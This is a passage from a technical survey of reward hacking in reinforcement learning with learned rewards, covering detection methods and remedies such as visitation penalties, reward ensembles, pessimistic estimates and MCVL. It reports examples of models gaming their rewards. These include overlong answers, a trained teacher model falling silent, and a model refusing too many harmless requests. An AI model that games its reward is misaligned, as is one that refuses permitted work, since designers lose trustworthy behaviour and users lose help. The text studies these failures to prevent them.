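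The test detects only the kinds of failure its designer anticipates. Gleave and colleagues' experiments include a seemingly reasonable probe, a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal. This policy also misses the mirage almost entirely, because the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward is only 0.00005 on its transitions.

Human review of high-scoring behaviour can show where the learned reward is wrong, so the designer doesn't have to guess. The designer trains a policy on the learned reward, saves the trajectories with the highest predicted returns, and has people watch them. Further optimisation will favour these trajectories, and people can easily recognise a failure such as an arm spinning beside its target. Reviewing several policies trained from scratch is better than reviewing one, because each may learn a different exploit. It also helps to repeat the review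 as training continues.

Reviewers can still miss problems they can't see or don't know to look for, such as a wrong figure in a long report. They may also have different aims from the designer, as the Atari labellers did, and they never see good behaviour that the learned reward underrates.

### Recovering the reward from the policy

*IR³* starts with a language model already trained on a reward learned from preferences, and infers from its answers what it was trained to maximise. For each prompt, a new reward network receives one answer from the trained model and four from the same model before that training, and learns to pick out the trained model's answer. Behaviour that became more common in training therefore gets a higher reward.

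The average rank correlation of 0.865 mentioned earlier comes from tests on five known reward models. The researchers also trained new language models on the recovered rewards. In a comparison judged by GPT-4, these won 45.8% to 49.2% of the time against models trained on the original rewards, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The recovered rewards are evidently close enough to the originals to reproduce most of the behaviour.

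One study looked for reward hacking by splitting the recovered reward into a sum of contributions from many features. Using answers already known to be hacked, it flagged the features whose contributions were unusually large for those answers, by at least two standard deviations. It flagged 22 features for a model that wrote overlong answers, including ones for restating a point and adding needless caveats, and 19 for a model that refused too many harmless requests.

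The table gives the probability that each method scores a randomly chosen hacked answer above a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. The simple rule differs for each kind of hacking.

| Kind of hacking | Learned reward alone | Simple rule | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimised synthetic reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Overlong answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive refusals | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

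The flagged features do best in all three cases, but a score of 0.86 still means that about one pair in seven is in the wrong order. The abstract also gives a precision of more than 90% for identifying hacking features, but that figure does not appear in the detection results.

The method's main limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that it needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hacking it is meant to detect. It may find more cases of a known problem, but it is much less likely to reveal an unknown one. It also works only after training, when the policy has already learned the exploit. Because it infers the reward from two models' answers, it provides little information about answers that neither model gives. A designer who still has the original reward network could split that network into features directly, avoiding the error introduced by recovering the reward, but would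 still have to decide which features count towards the true reward.

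## Which remedies work, and how far?

When an optimiser maximises the predicted return, any regret arises because the reward network overrates the chosen policy or underrates the best one. Retraining the network on the agent's latest behaviour can correct both errors, at least for behaviour that somebody labels. Most other remedies target only the overrating. They keep the policy in states where the learned reward is reliable, replace the predicted return with a deliberately low estimate, or check new experience before the agent learns from it. Each of these can make the underrating worse, because the best policy may differ from the training data as much as a harmful one does.

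### Penalising unfamiliar states

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy whose behaviour is acceptable, such as a model of ordinary human driving. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between learned and true rewards over the base policy's visits, and let $\hat\sigma$ and $\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards over those visits. With returns expressed as averages per step, they prove that any policy $\pi$ improves on the base policy $\pi_0$ by at least

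$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_0) \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma}{\rho}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_0)}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ between the two visitation distributions is the ratio of the new policy's visits to the base policy's visits in each state, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. It is infinite if the new policy visits any state that the base policy never visits. Maximising the right-hand side amounts to maximising the predicted return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda = \hat\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$.

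Suppose a base policy visits state C from the earlier example only 0.1% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B. The correlation is then 0.82 and $\lambda$ is 0.30. The base policy scores 0.50 on the penalised objective, always choosing A scores 0.70, and always choosing C scores −4.44. The highest-scoring policy chooses A 98.3% of the time and C 1.7%. Its true return is 0.90, compared with 0.49 for the base policy.

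If C makes up 1% of the visits, as in the original example, the correlation drops to 0.005. The penalty is then so strong that no policy scores noticeably above the base policy. A reward that is right on 99% of visits can be almost useless for this method if its errors on the other 1% are large enough.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five tasks. Four used a faulty reward written by hand. For instance, a traffic reward for average speed led the unpenalised agent to block motorway on-ramps, and a reward for controlling blood glucose gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. The fifth task used a small reward model learned from preferences to train a language model, and a larger one as the gold reward model. The table shows median true returns over five runs.

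| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same | – |

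Both penalties use the chi-squared divergence. The penalty on actions compares the probabilities of actions in each state. Language-model developers usually make the same comparison, but with KL divergence. With KL divergence, the language model scored 16.81. The two penalties are the same for a language model that gives a single answer to each prompt, because it has no later states to drift into.

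In the glucose task, a policy can stay close to the base policy's actions by giving only slightly less insulin at every step, yet the patient's glucose can still drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on which states the policy visits detects this drift. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty based on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement.

The visitation penalty prevented the collapse in every task. It achieved about 85% of the possible gain over the base policy in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by its true return, which a designer couldn't see.

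The method needs an extra network to estimate the visit ratios, and a poorly trained one weakens the protection. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that the original implementation updated this network too rarely. The resulting policies still took some actions in states where the base policy never took them, but did so much less often when the network received more updates.

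### When the base policy is an imitation

A designer with only demonstrations has to train the base policy to imitate them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that keeping a policy close to this imitator may not keep it close to the demonstrator.

Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but the imitator has never seen this situation and assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to pressing the button. A policy that always presses it has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person.

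Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every possible computer program and gives more weight to those that are shorter or better predict the demonstrations. For each program that fits, a slightly longer one fits equally well because it behaves identically until some unprecedented event, and then maximises the reward. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the longer programs keep at least a millionth of the weight of the originals. Switching to maximising the reward then adds at most 14 nats to a policy's KL divergence from the imitator, however long the policy continues afterwards. More demonstrations help only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

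No practical system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so they also trained a real language model, Mixtral. The trained model played a teacher in a written conversation, and the original Mixtral played the student. A sentiment classifier gave higher reward when the student's replies were more positive. They limited the KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once the teacher had gone silent, staying silent added very little KL divergence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the trained one 85% of the time with a KL limit of 10 nats and 89% with a limit of 20. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains such a teacher. If they are right, the trained policy is more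 than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training text, even though it is within 10 nats of the imitator.

The experiment supports the claim that a policy can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the theorem, since silence would be simple even if it didn't maximise the reward. The researchers also discarded one of the seven trained agents for earning too little reward.

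The argument is weaker against the chi-squared penalty. Always pressing the button gives $\sqrt{\chi^2} \approx 32$ instead of 6.9 nats, and the switch with a penalty of 14 nats can have a $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of about 1,000. But this protection depends on estimating tiny probabilities accurately, and Liu and colleagues' results show that such estimates easily go wrong.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If one plausible model assigns zero probability to pressing the button, so does the imitator. If the true demonstrator is in the set, a policy is at least as far from the imitator as from the demonstrator, so limiting its distance from the imitator also limits its distance from the demonstrator.

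The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks for help. These requests become rarer over time. However, nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model, so the remedy remains untested.

### Low estimates of the return

A low estimate can remove the overrating term from the regret altogether. Let $L(\pi)$ be an estimate that never exceeds the true return of any policy, and let the optimiser choose the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $L$. Then $J(\hat\pi) \ge L(\hat\pi) \ge L(\pi^*)$, so

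$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) - L(\pi^*).$$

Only the uncertainty about the best policy remains. Suppose the estimated returns of policies A, B and C are 1 ± 0.2, 0 ± 0.2 and 5 ± 12. The low estimates are 0.8, −0.2 and −7, so an optimiser that maximises the low estimate chooses A, although C has the highest average estimate.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* proves such a result for rewards learned from preferences, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The pessimistic method takes all the weights that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best ones, and scores each policy by the lowest return that any of them gives it. If the comparisons cover the good actions well enough, the regret shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $d$ is the number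 of features and $n$ the number of comparisons. Collecting four times as many comparisons therefore halves the regret. By contrast, optimising a policy with only the best-fitting weights can leave an expected regret that never shrinks if labellers compare some pair of actions only once.

This is a strong argument for pessimism, but large neural networks don't supply a reliable set of plausible weights. The paper suggests using offline methods such as conservative Q-learning instead, but that method doesn't correct errors in the learned reward.

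### Several reward models at once

Developers of language models often approximate a low estimate of the reward by training several reward models on the same preferences. For each answer, they can use the lowest score, or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested two cautious ways of combining an ensemble's scores, using a gold reward model as the true reward. With best-of-n sampling, neither led to over-optimisation, even with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, whereas taking the plain average did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Ensembles also reduced over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, but eliminating it required a small KL penalty. At every strength of that penalty, final performance with the two cautious scores was at least as good as with a single reward model. The benefit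 also held for larger models and datasets.

Training and running several reward models multiplies the computation required. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces it by giving one network three separate output layers. In tests with a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, this also helped prevent the decline in gold reward that occurred with a single output.

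The main weakness of an ensemble is that its members can share errors. If three models each have a 10% chance of badly overrating some answer, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three overrate it is 0.1%. If they learned the same spurious feature from the same data, that chance is still 10%. Members that are separate output layers on one network seem especially likely to share errors.

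Liu and colleagues compared their own method with an ensemble method proposed by Eisenstein and colleagues in 2023, and found that the ensemble improved a language model's true return only slightly over the base policy. They also suggest combining the two methods, using the ensemble to provide a better learned reward.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Risk-averse training uses a probability distribution over rewards. It maximises a blend of the average return and a low one, for instance

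$$w \cdot \text{mean} + (1-w)\cdot\text{5th percentile},$$

with $w$ between 0 and 1. The average of the worst few per cent of returns can replace the percentile. Brown, Niekum and Petrik proposed a method of this kind for imitation learning in 2020. The choice of $w$ can decide the outcome. With the Breakout predictions from before the extra rankings, the mean would need at least 87% of the weight for the policy that scored 401 to beat the one that does nothing.

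Liu and colleagues take the most cautious option and train the policy against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the learned one. For each policy, they derive this worst reward exactly, which gives a guaranteed improvement of at least

$$\sigma\left(\rho\,z - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - z^2}\right), \qquad z = \frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_0)}{\hat\sigma}.$$

In the example where C makes up 0.1% of visits, this guarantees that always choosing A improves on the base policy by at least 0.32. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees at least 0.24, and the actual improvement is 0.51.

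The worst reward may be one that nobody would want, which makes the policy needlessly cautious. Liu and colleagues therefore also consider restricting the rewards to sums of known features, such as vehicle speed, acceleration and distance to the next car, with nonnegative weights. This restriction also lets a designer see which features make a policy vulnerable.

Across the experiments, both versions had better worst-case returns than the visitation penalty, which is unsurprising because the methods maximise worst-case returns. Their true returns were competitive. The version with known features did worse when the true reward depended on a feature the designer had left out.

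Liu and colleagues choose the correlation without using the true reward. They train with several values and keep the policy with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, but they are not guaranteed to match the actual correlations.

### Screening what the agent learns from

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, check individual experiences instead of penalising whole policies. Their method, MCVL, first trains a reward model and a value network on data that contain no reward hacking. When a new step earns a reward that differs clearly from the model's prediction, the algorithm trains two copies of the agent, one with the step and one without it. It then runs both policies and scores them with the current reward model and value network. If the copy trained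 with the step scores lower, the algorithm discards the step.

In one gridworld, for example, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives 5 points, and repeatedly collecting them moves the box down. A single visit to the cell looks worthwhile, but the policy that learns from it neglects the box, so the original reward model gives that policy a lower score. Comparing the agent before and after one update didn't reliably prevent hacking, because its behaviour had hardly changed by then.

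Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each. In all seven, it performed about as well on the true reward as an agent trained on that reward. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual. In one gridworld, where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, MCVL worked only when the researchers gave it a simulator that tracked the real state of the plants.

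They also tried using the reward model without the check, frozen after its initial training. This worked as well as the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so much of the benefit came from clean data. But in the gridworld where a supervisor is sometimes absent, removing the check led to reward hacking. In one run with the four-legged Ant, the predicted return rose far above any achievable true return while the robot's performance collapsed.

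If the reward model and value network estimate every relevant return to within $\varepsilon$, accepting a step lowers the true return by at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with rejecting it. This limit applies to each decision separately, so small losses could add up. The check also can't detect an exploit that the reward model already scores highly, such as collecting speed boosts in a boat race instead of finishing, which is a serious limitation for rewards learned from demonstrations. If a frozen network supplies both the reward and the prediction, the two always agree and the check never runs, so a designer would need a second, more reliable model to do the scoring.

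### Discounting doubtful rewards

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* gives an action's reward less weight when several value networks disagree about the action's value or when annotators disagree about the reward. The abstract reports up to 93.6% fewer reward hacking incidents in experiments with simulated annotators, with the largest reduction in gridworlds.

The method assumes that large reward errors occur only where uncertainty is high. But value networks trained on the same wrong reward can produce the same wrong value, so only disagreement among the annotators would reveal the error. If the annotators also share a mistaken view, nothing lowers the weight. Learning is proven to converge to a single answer, but that answer may still be wrong.

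### Checking that the robot holds the object

Some errors are specific enough to test for directly. In *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) learn a reward from 30 expert demonstrations per task. A model that interprets images and text divides the videos into stages, such as approaching, grasping and moving an object. Another network learns to recognise the current stage, and the agent receives more reward for later stages and for progress within a stage. In a task with four stages, an agent halfway through the third receives 0.5 for the two completed stages and 0.125 for its progress in the third, giving a total of 0.625.

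If an image differs too much from the demonstrations, the system resets the agent to the first stage. In grasping tasks, another network must confirm a stable grasp before the agent can earn rewards for later stages. In two of the tasks, the agent often carried on with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way without this check.

The learned rewards worked well in most of the 14 simulated tasks. Agents succeeded 96% of the time at pulling a cube and 94% at pushing one, about as often as with a hand-written reward. They did worse at picking up a cube, succeeding 63% of the time compared with 96% with a hand-written reward. Agents that simply copied the same demonstrations succeeded at most 13% of the time in these three tasks.

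The agent receives a reward of 1 from the simulator for completing the task, in addition to the learned reward. Yang and colleagues don't report what happens without the tests for unfamiliar images, so their experiments provide evidence for the grasp check but little for those tests. On a real robot, they scored videos but didn't train a policy.

### What each remedy needs

The remedies rest on different assumptions, and researchers have tested only a few of them on rewards learned from demonstrations.

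| Remedy | Main assumption | Rewards used in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Visitation penalty | Learned and true rewards correlate on the base policy's visits | Hand-written; learned from preferences in one task |
| Pessimistic imitator | The true demonstrator is among the plausible models | None, theory only |
| Pessimistic reward estimate | The comparisons cover good actions, and the features are known | Learned from preferences in simulations |
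| Reward ensemble | The members make different mistakes | Learned from preferences over text |
| Worst-case training | The true reward has the assumed correlation | Hand-written; learned from preferences in one task |
| MCVL | The initial data contain no hacking, and its model scores hacking low | Faulty rewards built into simulations |
| Uncertainty discounting | Reward errors are small where uncertainty is low | Simulated annotations |
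| Stage and grasp checks | The task's stages always come in the same order | Learned from expert videos, plus a success signal |

### Does caution rule out improvement?

A common objection to this caution is that it discards the main advantage of learning a reward. Brown and colleagues' Atari policies outscored their demonstrations by playing in ways that the recordings didn't contain. A strict penalty on unfamiliar states would have discouraged such play, just as it discourages exploits of the learned reward.

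Opryshko and colleagues tested the objection in their four gridworlds. They took a safe base policy, a policy that hacks the reward and a good policy trained on the true reward, and looked for any strength of the visitation penalty that would rank the good policy first. Suppose the base, hacking and good policies have rewards of 10, 100 and 20, and the hacking and good policies are at distances of 6 and 5 from the base policy. The good policy beats the base policy only if the strength is below 2, but it beats the hacking policy only if the strength is above 80, so no strength ranks it first.

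With one way of turning the agents' value estimates into policies, a suitable penalty strength existed in every run of one gridworld and in no run of the other three. With chi-squared divergence and policies that took a random action 5% of the time, one existed in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs in the four gridworlds. The researchers designed MCVL as an alternative. They also compared only three fixed policies, so an optimiser might still have found a useful compromise. But the results show that a penalty strong enough to stop hacking can also exclude the best policy.

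One reply is that a policy can improve a great deal without doing anything new. Measured over whole games, a policy that tunnels in every game has a $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of only 3 if the player tunnels in one game out of ten, but about 100 if the player tunnels in one game out of 10,000. A varied base policy therefore leaves more room for improvement than recordings of one consistent expert, and the gains in the traffic and glucose tasks show that the improvement can be large. A varied base policy doesn't help with behaviour that it never shows.

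Cohen and colleagues accept the objection and consider the lost performance worthwhile when a bad policy could be catastrophic. They expect their approach to allow somewhat better than human performance, but not the best possible. That trade-off is reasonable for a system that controls something irreplaceable, but less persuasive for a game, where a failed policy wastes only computing time.

The more promising reply is to relax the caution as evidence accumulates. A designer can let the agent try unfamiliar behaviour in a simulator or under supervision, have people rank the results, and correct the reward. In Breakout, this took only two extra rankings. The agent then has to avoid only behaviour that nobody has yet judged, but someone still has to notice which behaviour is worth judging and be able to tell whether it is good.
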